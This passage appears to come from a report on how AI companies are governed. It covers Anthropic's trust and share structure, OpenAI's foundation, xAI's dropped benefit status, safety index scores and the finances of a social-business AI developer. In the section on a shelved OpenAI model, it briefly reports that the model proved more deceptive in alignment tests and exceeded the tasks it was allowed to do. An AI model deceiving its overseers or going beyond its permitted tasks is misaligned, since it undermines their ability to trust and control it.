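Class A holders otherwise decide very little. Anthropic warns in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. They can sell their shares, and holders of $2 million worth of stock, a tiny stake in a company that investors expected to be worth $1.5 trillion, can sue over how the directors balance profit with the mission.

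The founders lose their special share if fewer than three of them remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days. According to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so stockholders can vote on only about a third of the seats in any year. Companies once widely used this structure to slow hostile takeovers. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no expiry date and would outlast the founders' share.

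The trust's power has also weakened a usual check on management. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

### Could the trust veto a change of purpose?

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Accounts differ on whether the trust can veto a change to that wording. Under the terms in the filing, the trust cannot itself veto an ordinary change of purpose, but the directors it elects can usually prevent one.

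Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter amendment and the stockholders must then vote on it. The trust has no say in that vote because, apart from electing directors, Class T has no vote on "matters submitted to stockholders generally". But the trust's four directors can refuse to propose the amendment, and the trustees could replace them if they wavered.

The founders control the second stage because their 50.1 percent is enough to pass or defeat an ordinary amendment without any public votes. To rewrite its purpose or stop being a PBC, Anthropic would need both the founders' votes and the approval of a board on which the trust's directors are a majority. An activist investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not force either change. But if the trust's directors and the founders both wanted to drop the word "responsibly", the other stockholders could not outvote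 them.

This protects the purpose from outside investors much better than PBC status does. But the purpose is worded so broadly that Anthropic could change its conduct a great deal without amending it. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

### Who can overrule the trust?

A mission lock is weaker if someone can remove the people who enforce it. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that would let "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a supermajority this stockholder override required.

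That secrecy became the main complaint about the trust. Outsiders could not tell whether investors could easily abolish it or had almost no power over it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* also mentions a separate voting agreement, which Anthropic had not published either. The trust appears to be a party to the agreement, which might require it to elect particular directors. loops argues that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should tell the public who controls it.

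One critic obtained an early version of the charter from the State of Delaware and published the relevant terms in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A clause about the trust's stock set two voting thresholds. Stockholders could meet the first through separate votes of different groups, including three-quarters of the votes of most preferred stock. The second was 85 percent of all general votes, excluding the trust's own. The clause matched Anthropic's description of the failsafe so poorly that the critic suspected the real override was in the trust agreement.

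The September 2026 charter supports that suspicion. In loops's reading, it contains no way to overrule the trustees. The trust's special stock can become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agree. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent would therefore have to come from the trust agreement.

The stock-market listing changed who could use an override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Other accounts of the employees' stock are consistent with this. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control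 Claude*, says the employees' class votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz's conclusion is still one commentator's interpretation, less certain than the founders' 50.1 percent voting control, which Anthropic states on the front page of its filing.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has largely reversed the purpose of the override. In 2023 it protected stockholders, including outside investors, in case the trustees behaved badly. Now Anthropic's leaders and employees could use it to remove a constraint on themselves. Outside investors seem to have lost the ability to act without the founders, since everyone other than the founders holds only 49.9 percent of the general vote.

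Employees might use their votes to protect the trust instead. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about dangerous AI, and the founders could not overrule the trust alone if they needed employees' consent. But employees also own stock that could make them rich, and they work for the founders they would have to oppose.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's stock ends up with someone who does not share the mission. KSL quotes the filing's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock did pass to such a holder, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which would leave Anthropic with roughly the protection of an ordinary PBC.

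Changes to the bylaws may also weaken the trust indirectly. At Ben & Jerry's, Magnum made three independent directors ineligible by changing the bylaws. Stockholders of a Delaware company can usually amend its bylaws, and Anthropic's founders have most of the general votes. A bylaw cannot override the charter, so the trust's safety depends on how precisely the charter protects the trust's power to choose directors.

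### Two disputed releases

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that would bring in $5 billion a year, but tests suggest it could help criminals break into hospital networks. The trust's four directors vote to hold it back for six months, and the other three vote to release it.

The board's decision to withhold the model would stand at first. The board could dismiss a chief executive who released it anyway. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to overturn the decision, because it does not let them replace the trust's directors. A stockholder could sue over the lost revenue, but Delaware's PBC law would probably protect directors who had studied the tests and had no conflict of interest.

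The founders could then turn to the employees. OpenAI's staff had no legal right to reverse their board's decision in 2023 and succeeded only because so many of them could have quit. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting. The directors would need to win over the staff, which OpenAI's board failed to do, perhaps by showing them the test results and explaining the delay.

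They would also need all four of the trust's seats filled. If the dispute had arisen in the summer of 2026, while one seat was vacant, the board would have split three to three, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie and released the model.

In a second case, the founders want to release the model, the trust's directors agree, and only the trustees object. The trustees could not block the release themselves. According to Popular AI, the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But notice only gives the trustees time to act through the board, and selling access to a model may not count as transferring it.

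The trustees could ask the four directors to reconsider. The directors would not have to obey, because they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They might sincerely believe that the benefits to customers outweigh the risk to hospitals.

As a last resort, the trustees could remove the four directors and elect others who would withdraw the model. They would have to find four qualified people willing to join the board during a public fight, and filling a single vacancy had taken them more than four months. By then, customers might have been using the model for weeks, and the founders and employees could have acted against the trust. The trustees have much more influence over the kind of board Anthropic has than over any one release.

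### A check that investors can accept

The best argument for this structure is that a company can have it and still raise enormous sums. A dividend ban like Yunus's would have driven away most of Anthropic's investors. The trust takes none of their profit, and in 2023 investors could expect to be able to overrule trustees who went badly wrong.

Fried, a law professor who criticized Ben & Jerry's directors, complained to Fortune (2026) that the directors "couldn't easily be removed" however much they damaged Unilever. An override solves part of that problem, but it is less reassuring to public stockholders now because only the founders and staff could use it, and they might value the mission or their own plans above the share price.

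Investors have nevertheless grown used to buying shares with little power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with especially promising companies may find it easier to keep control, so the figures do not show that founder control raises returns. But they help explain why investors accepted Anthropic's terms.

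Defenders can also point to the trustees' independence. None of them would lose anything if a delay cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, and none of the four serving at the time of the October filing was a company director.

Critics reply that the founders have the decisive power. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left. This seems right for most decisions. The founders include the chief executive and president, control the general vote, and may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help. KSL quotes Anthropic's view that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if that is true now, the arrangement does little to restrain founders who change their minds but keep their staff's loyalty.

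Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The filing promises trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the four trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
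- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety research. They do not evaluate models themselves, so they could make up for this by choosing directors who understand the risks. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently chosen by the trust. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, experience relevant to judging whether a useful product is safe enough to sell. But neither director specializes in AI, so both must rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

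A third criticism is that the trustees' task is very close to the directors' own. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees should be able to balance the public's interests "alongside the interests of Anthropic's stockholders". The 2026 filing likewise describes the trust as helping to ensure that Anthropic balances its goals as a PBC. In the hospital case, the trustees could therefore conclude in good faith that $5 billion a year justified some risk. A trust whose only purpose was safety would have to give the money less weight, but investors would have been much less likely to accept it.

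### How the trust compares with OpenAI's foundation

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26% at the 2025 restructuring |
| Choice of directors | Elects a majority | Appoints all of them |
| Power over a model's release | Only through the directors it elects | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| Role in changing the purpose | Its directors can refuse to propose a change | The company needs its written approval |
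| Rule for safety decisions | Directors balance the mission with other interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Who could end its control | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Its own directors, after notice to two attorneys general |

OpenAI's foundation has stronger rights than Anthropic's trustees, especially over releases, and two public officials oversee it. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and a costly delay would reduce the foundation's wealth. Anthropic's trustees have neither problem, so they are better placed to judge the company's decisions impartially. They would find it harder to enforce an unpopular judgment, especially while the founders remain and have the staff's support.

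## Have these structures changed what AI companies do?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can both intervene when a decision threatens the mission, but decisions that either one changed are much harder to find. The clearest candidate comes from Zico Kolter, who testified that his safety committee twice asked OpenAI to delay a model. Outsiders can't tell how much those delays set OpenAI back.

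### What would count as evidence?

Suppose Tarn Filters is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a clean-water trust elects most of its directors. Tarn delays the filter that leaked arsenic in a few tests and gives up $3 million a year. The structure deserves the credit only if:

- the delay really cost Tarn money
- the trust, its directors or a rule in the charter brought the delay about
- an ordinary company in the same position would have launched the filter

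An ordinary company might also have waited, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and Mara might have insisted on waiting under any charter. Each episode has at least three possible explanations: the legal structure, the leaders' convictions, and commercial or reputational interest. These factors can also work together, as when a trust's directors protect a principled chief executive from investors.

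This standard will miss some real effects, because an executive who expects the board to reject a plan may drop it before anyone votes. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well these companies govern themselves because the companies have to publish so little. A lack of evidence is therefore only a weak sign that a structure does nothing, though it doesn't justify crediting the structure with an effect.

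### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that tied its safeguards to the abilities of its models. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger protections. Many people understood this as a promise to stop training and releasing models whenever the protections fell behind, even if other companies did not stop. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment.

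Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now commits to delays only when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker.

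Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that the strictest requirements might be impossible for any single company to meet.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had pushed for it for about a year. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He also doubts that any leading AI company would ever pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

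Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were firmer than that.

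Under the policy, the board approves any change "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this rule, the trustees heard about the rewrite in advance and the directors approved it. The announcement does not mention the trustees or their advice. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April, so they could not have blocked the February change by themselves.

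Having the trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known safety commitment. Keeping it would have been costly, and no one has reported that the trust or its directors fought for it. Anthropic's motives are less clear. Karnofsky argues, with apparent sincerity, that the old policy was bad for safety. But Anthropic also raised about $30 billion that month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), and a company that had to justify that much new investment would want to avoid a pause anyway.

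The new policy did give the trust more to do. If Anthropic justifies a dangerous model largely by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the trust and the board must both approve the report that makes the argument, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In April Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A refusal by the trustees to give their approval would be far better evidence that the trust affects what Anthropic does than anything available now. But these powers come from a voluntary policy, which the board can change after consulting the trust.

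The February decision came up again on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a statement saying Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed it. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

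Anthropic believes that a careful company has to stay near the front to have any influence, and it uses this argument both to justify the new policy and as its main defense against the charge of racing. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they may agree on little except that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. In their statement, they judge the company but give no new information about what the trustees or directors did.

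### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Three days after publishing the weaker policy, Anthropic put much of its business at risk by refusing to allow the US Defense Department "all lawful uses" of its models. It insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense officials called the exceptions unnecessary because both uses were already illegal.

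Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on February 27. An official said that if Anthropic refused, the government would use the Defense Production Act to compel it to cooperate. The government would also label the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of government work even when other contractors supplied them. Anthropic let the deadline pass, and at 5:14 p.m. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label.

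The threat came first, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking. Insiders told Axios that a lasting ban would cost the company tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Anthropic says it has lost billions. These estimates come from people with an interest in the dispute, but even a fraction of those losses would be serious.

The courts have split over the punishment, which Hegseth imposed through two designations under different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Engadget's *Court temporarily blocks US government from labeling Anthropic*. She struck that designation down in August. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals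 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, and the court had not ruled on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

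Some critics doubt how much Anthropic's two exceptions protect anyone. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". According to the index, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

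### Was it the trust or the chief executive?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the structure explains the refusal. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Eldar and Ørberg say it does, applying their distinction between companies that carry out a nonprofit's mission and companies that earn money for the nonprofit. They argue that Anthropic's leaders would struggle to present a controversial contract as good for the mission, while OpenAI's can defend the same contract as a way to raise money for charity.

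Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* reaches the opposite conclusion, attributing the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's behavior to conviction rather than corporate form. OpenAI had the most elaborate mission controls in the industry but did not visibly resist the government, while Anthropic had weaker controls and "a leader willing to absorb existential commercial risk".

The public facts fit Goldblatt's explanation better. Amodei met Hegseth in person during the dispute, and Eldar and Ørberg cite no vote, advice or warning from the trust or its directors. Eldar and Ørberg plausibly explain why each company's leaders might lean one way, but they give no evidence that the leaders reasoned like this.

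The trust could still have helped in a less visible way. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports a lack of support from the company's investors. In many start-ups, unhappy investors have enough board seats to push a chief executive to settle. At Anthropic, investors with preferred stock seem to have elected only one director, partly because the trust had filled other seats. That may have made it easier for Amodei to refuse. But nobody has reported that investors tried to overrule or remove him, and a founder with a majority of the votes would have had the same protection without a trust.

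Anthropic also had a practical reason to refuse. Fortune's *Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (2026) mentions speculation that some Anthropic staff would resign if the company gave in. In 2018 Google, an ordinary corporation, decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. Google's decision shows that a company can refuse military work without a mission lock. But the contract was tiny compared with what Anthropic risked, so it doesn't show that an ordinary company would have gone as far.

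The refusal easily meets the test of cost. It is the best evidence so far that a leading AI company will give up a great deal of money on principle, but little evidence links the decision to the trust.

### OpenAI signs instead

OpenAI had been negotiating with the same officials. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz quotes a news account of a framework that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reached before Anthropic's deadline passed. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that shortly after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal containing every safety term Anthropic had sought, plus additional guardrails.

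If OpenAI's description is accurate, it kept the limits that Anthropic had defended. It is odd, then, that the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI just after punishing Anthropic for demanding them. The wording of the two contracts may have differed in important ways, or the dispute may have become political, as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, suggests in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats the contract itself as ordinary commerce, in which a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms finds another.

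Nobody has reported that the foundation's safety committee reviewed the contract. The committee may not have had the right to stop it, since it is unclear whether a military contract counts as a safety issue under the agreement with California. Any company that wanted a large customer could have made the same choice as OpenAI, so the episode is not evidence that the foundation changed anything.

### A shelved model and three dismissals

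In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model for safety reasons. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

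Shelving a finished model costs money, although the gap was short because OpenAI released a successor in November. It is less clear who decided to shelve the model. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can overrule a decision to release. OpenAI's safety chief gave the public explanation, and nobody has reported that the committee stepped in.

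OpenAI's leaders may simply have thought the model was too dangerous. They also had strong legal and commercial reasons to wait. California's attorney general was already investigating the company after the Hugging Face hack. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been reckless for a company in that position, whatever its charter.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem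 was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was part of his job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. The dispute matters to the foundation because its safety committee depends on employees to report problems. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If so, the committee could keep all its formal powers and still learn too little to use them. There has been no public sign that the committee investigated the dismissals or took a position on them.

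### xAI drops its benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its mission commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, which traced the filings, xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 with an ordinary charter and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". In May 2024 it amended its charter again and ended that status.

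xAI dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation without announcing it, and the change became public only in August 2025, more than a year later. After the change, xAI still described itself to a court as a Nevada benefit corporation in November 2024, when it joined the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. It repeated the claim as late as May 2025.

Outsiders could have done very little even if they had known, because benefit corporation laws generally give them no standing to sue. The stockholders, who might have objected, had invested in a company that Musk ran. OpenAI, as the defendant, could have told the judge that the description was false, but that would not have restored xAI's status.

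The status lasted only thirteen months, which is too short to show whether it affected xAI's conduct. The company's later record is poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had promised. It also removed specific danger thresholds from its draft safety policy, some of which Grok 4 had already exceeded. The legal change may not have caused any of this, because a leader who cares little about a company's purpose is likely both to drop the charter and to neglect the safeguards.

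### Do safety scores follow legal form?

Comparing whole companies avoids relying on a few episodes. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety testing, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-assessment organization SaferAI, instead scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the companies that appear in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the index:

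| Company | Legal form in 2026 | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Written safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a foundation | 2.10 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 1.76 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.06 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.62 | 0.88 | None published |
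| xAI | Former benefit corporation | 1.23 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.37 | 0.47 | None published |

The two PBCs come first on every measure. Nine companies can form 36 different pairs, so if legal form had nothing to do with the scores, the two PBCs would take the top two places in the 2026 index only about 3 percent of the time.

But the scores partly reward the structures themselves. "Company Structure & Mandate" is one of the index's four governance indicators, so a company can earn credit for having a trust even if the trust hasn't done anything yet. Stelling and colleagues likewise score what companies write down, not whether they do it. Their figure for Anthropic applies to a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

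The differences among ordinary companies are also much larger than the gap between them and the PBCs. OpenAI scores 0.27 points above Google DeepMind, while DeepMind scores 1.54 points above DeepSeek. OpenAI and DeepMind have the same grade in three of the index's six areas and are one step apart in the others. G42, an ordinary technology company from Abu Dhabi, had the third-highest score for its written policy, at 24 percent. SaferAI had helped to write that policy, so the score may reflect good advice more than G42's ownership.

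OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, between the two editions of the index in the table, with no visible improvement relative to DeepMind and Meta. Its score rose by 0.18 points, while DeepMind's rose by 0.25 and Meta's by 0.26, though neither had made a comparable change. This difference-in-differences comparison is crude because OpenAI was already under a charity's control before the conversion, and the index has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

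The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach danger limits. Two of these companies have elaborate mission locks and two have none, but all four compete for the same customers and researchers, so competition seems to have mattered more than the charters here.

Even with better measurements, there are too few companies to settle the question. The two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are not really independent cases, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Selection is also a problem, because founders who worried about advanced AI would probably have hired safety researchers and published safety policies even under ordinary charters.

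Google DeepMind is the closest thing to a comparison. Its founders had similar worries and spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. DeepMind now scores only slightly below OpenAI. That suggests the founders' concerns explain more of the ranking than the charters do, though Google's wealth may also have helped DeepMind pay for safety work.

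## Could a leading AI developer be run as a social business?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend on investors or a parent company that expects a profit. If one of them were a social business in Muhammad Yunus's sense, its investors would get back only what they had put in. This model fits the companies' stated missions quite well but their finances badly.

### What Yunus has said about AI

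Yunus has warned about AI for years but has said little about who should own the companies that build it. NDTV's *AI Can Transform Humans Into Beggars* reports that in 2018 he wanted a cap on the use of AI. He also disliked the idea of a state basic income for people who lost their jobs to AI, because they would no longer support themselves.

Yunus came closer to the subject in a May 2024 speech in Paris, described in Yunus Centre's *Yunus on European Social Business Tour* (2024). He distinguished AI that people control from "autonomous intelligence", which would pursue its own objectives and might end human existence. He thought greed could bring it about by accident. He complained that people had chosen to use technology to make money when it could end poverty and disease. That September, as head of Bangladesh's interim government, he repeated the warning to the United Nations, according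 to BSS's *CA voices concern over development of 'autonomous intelligence'* (2024).

A social business would be his obvious remedy, but in Paris he did not propose one for AI developers. In a later UN speech on social business and technology, covered by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, he called in general terms for an economy that puts human well-being above accumulating wealth. The main topics UNB lists for his centre's 2026 Social Business Day include poverty, health care and education, but not AI.

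### Seven principles and one AI company

| Yunus's principle | Could a leading AI developer follow it? |
|---|---|
| Aim to solve a social problem | On paper, though "benefiting humanity" names no particular problem |
| Pay its own way | Perhaps, once it has grown |
| Give investors back only what they put in | Not while it needs tens of billions of dollars from them |
| Keep the profit and spend it on the business | Yes |
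| Respect gender and the environment | At a price |
| Pay market wages and offer better conditions | With difficulty, because competitors pay partly in shares |
| Do it with joy | Nobody could check |

Keeping profit in the company is the easiest condition to meet, because a company that is still building data centers can spend everything it earns. The environmental condition is harder. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points to the electricity and water that data centers use, and argues that people usually use more of a technology when it becomes more efficient. A developer could pay extra for clean power and build more slowly, but it would fall behind competitors that did neither.

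The ban on returns is the condition that fails outright, because of how much money these companies raise.

### From $130 million to $117 billion

OpenAI's donors gave about $130 million in its early years as a charity. In February 2026 the company announced $110 billion of new investment, about 850 times as much, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), a rate that would have used up all the early donations in about 33 hours. Its revenue that year was $13 billion.

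Anthropic raised even more when it went public. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). The company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

That money will not last long. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. Zinner puts the amount due in the first twelve months at $70.7 billion. At that pace, the money Anthropic had just raised would alone cover its commitments for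 about 20 months.

### Lending $100 billion without interest

Suppose investors lent a social-business version of Anthropic $100 billion, and it repaid them in a single payment after ten years. If they could have earned 7 percent a year elsewhere, they would have finished with:

$100 billion × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $197 billion

They would therefore give up about $97 billion. As with the retired engineer's loan to Tarn, about 49 percent of the money, or $49 billion, would in effect be a gift.

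Giving USA, an annual survey of American philanthropy, estimates that Americans gave $592.5 billion to charity in 2024. The $97 billion equals about 16 percent of that, but it builds up over a decade. The $49 billion is a fairer comparison because it is the gift's value on the day of the loan. A single funding round at one company would therefore take a gift equal to about 8 percent of a year's charitable donations in the United States.

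Seven percent is also a modest return for backing a company that might fail. Investors who wanted 20 percent a year for that risk would give up about $519 billion, and the gift in their loan would be worth about $84 billion.

Suppliers such as chipmakers might lend to an AI developer without interest for commercial reasons. Danone accepted no dividends in Bangladesh partly because it was learning how to sell to poor customers, and a chipmaker could similarly benefit by selling more chips. If it lent a developer $10 billion on Yunus's terms, and the developer spent it all on its chips, the chipmaker might make $5 billion in profit on the sale. The loan would cost it about $4.9 billion in lost returns, leaving it slightly ahead. But it would gain only if it could not have sold the same chips to someone else, and during a shortage it easily could.

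Anthropic's actual suppliers negotiated better terms for themselves. Most of the seven companies in the private sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their nonvoting shares have the same claim on profits as anyone else's. Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, though there is no evidence that the suppliers have used these rights to pressure the company.

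### Staff, competitors and results

Yunus wants staff to earn the market wage. At AI companies that wage includes shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. At the offer price of $83, each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. A social business could pay high salaries and cash bonuses, but it would need the money immediately, and it could not offer staff a stake that might grow a hundredfold.

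Some researchers would accept lower pay, as they already do at universities. Staff without shares could also judge a dismissal or a delay more impartially than OpenAI's employees, who had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back in 2023. But a company that attracts only researchers willing to give up a fortune has fewer people to choose from.

Competitors would not follow Yunus's rules. A yogurt company that falls behind Danone can still sell yogurt in its own district, but AI customers can switch suppliers quickly. Anthropic's filing, which Rubio-Licht quotes, says its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models and that much of it "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A social business with an older model would have to charge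 less for it and would have no investors willing to cover the loss.

The benefit would also be hard to measure. Researchers could test Grameen Danone's yogurt in a randomized trial, and could test an AI tutor in schools the same way. But a measure of "benefit to humanity" would have to count a pupil learning algebra, a clerk losing a job and a criminal breaking into a hospital's network, and these have no common unit. The harms that worry AI developers most are rare or have never happened, so a company could report excellent results every year until one occurred.

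### Could growing sales pay for it?

A company with customers can fund some of its own growth. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, and its operating expenses were slightly higher, at $17.5 billion. Excluding stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, it made a profit of about 15 percent of revenue, or roughly $2.6 billion. At that quarterly rate, it would need more than eleven years to save $117 billion.

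The finances look better if sales keep growing. Anthropic would need revenue of about $105 billion a year to cover the $448 billion due before the end of 2030, not counting other costs such as salaries. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and one more quarter of growth at the same 47 percent would bring that to $100 billion. A leading AI company could therefore quite possibly support itself from sales one day, as Yunus requires.

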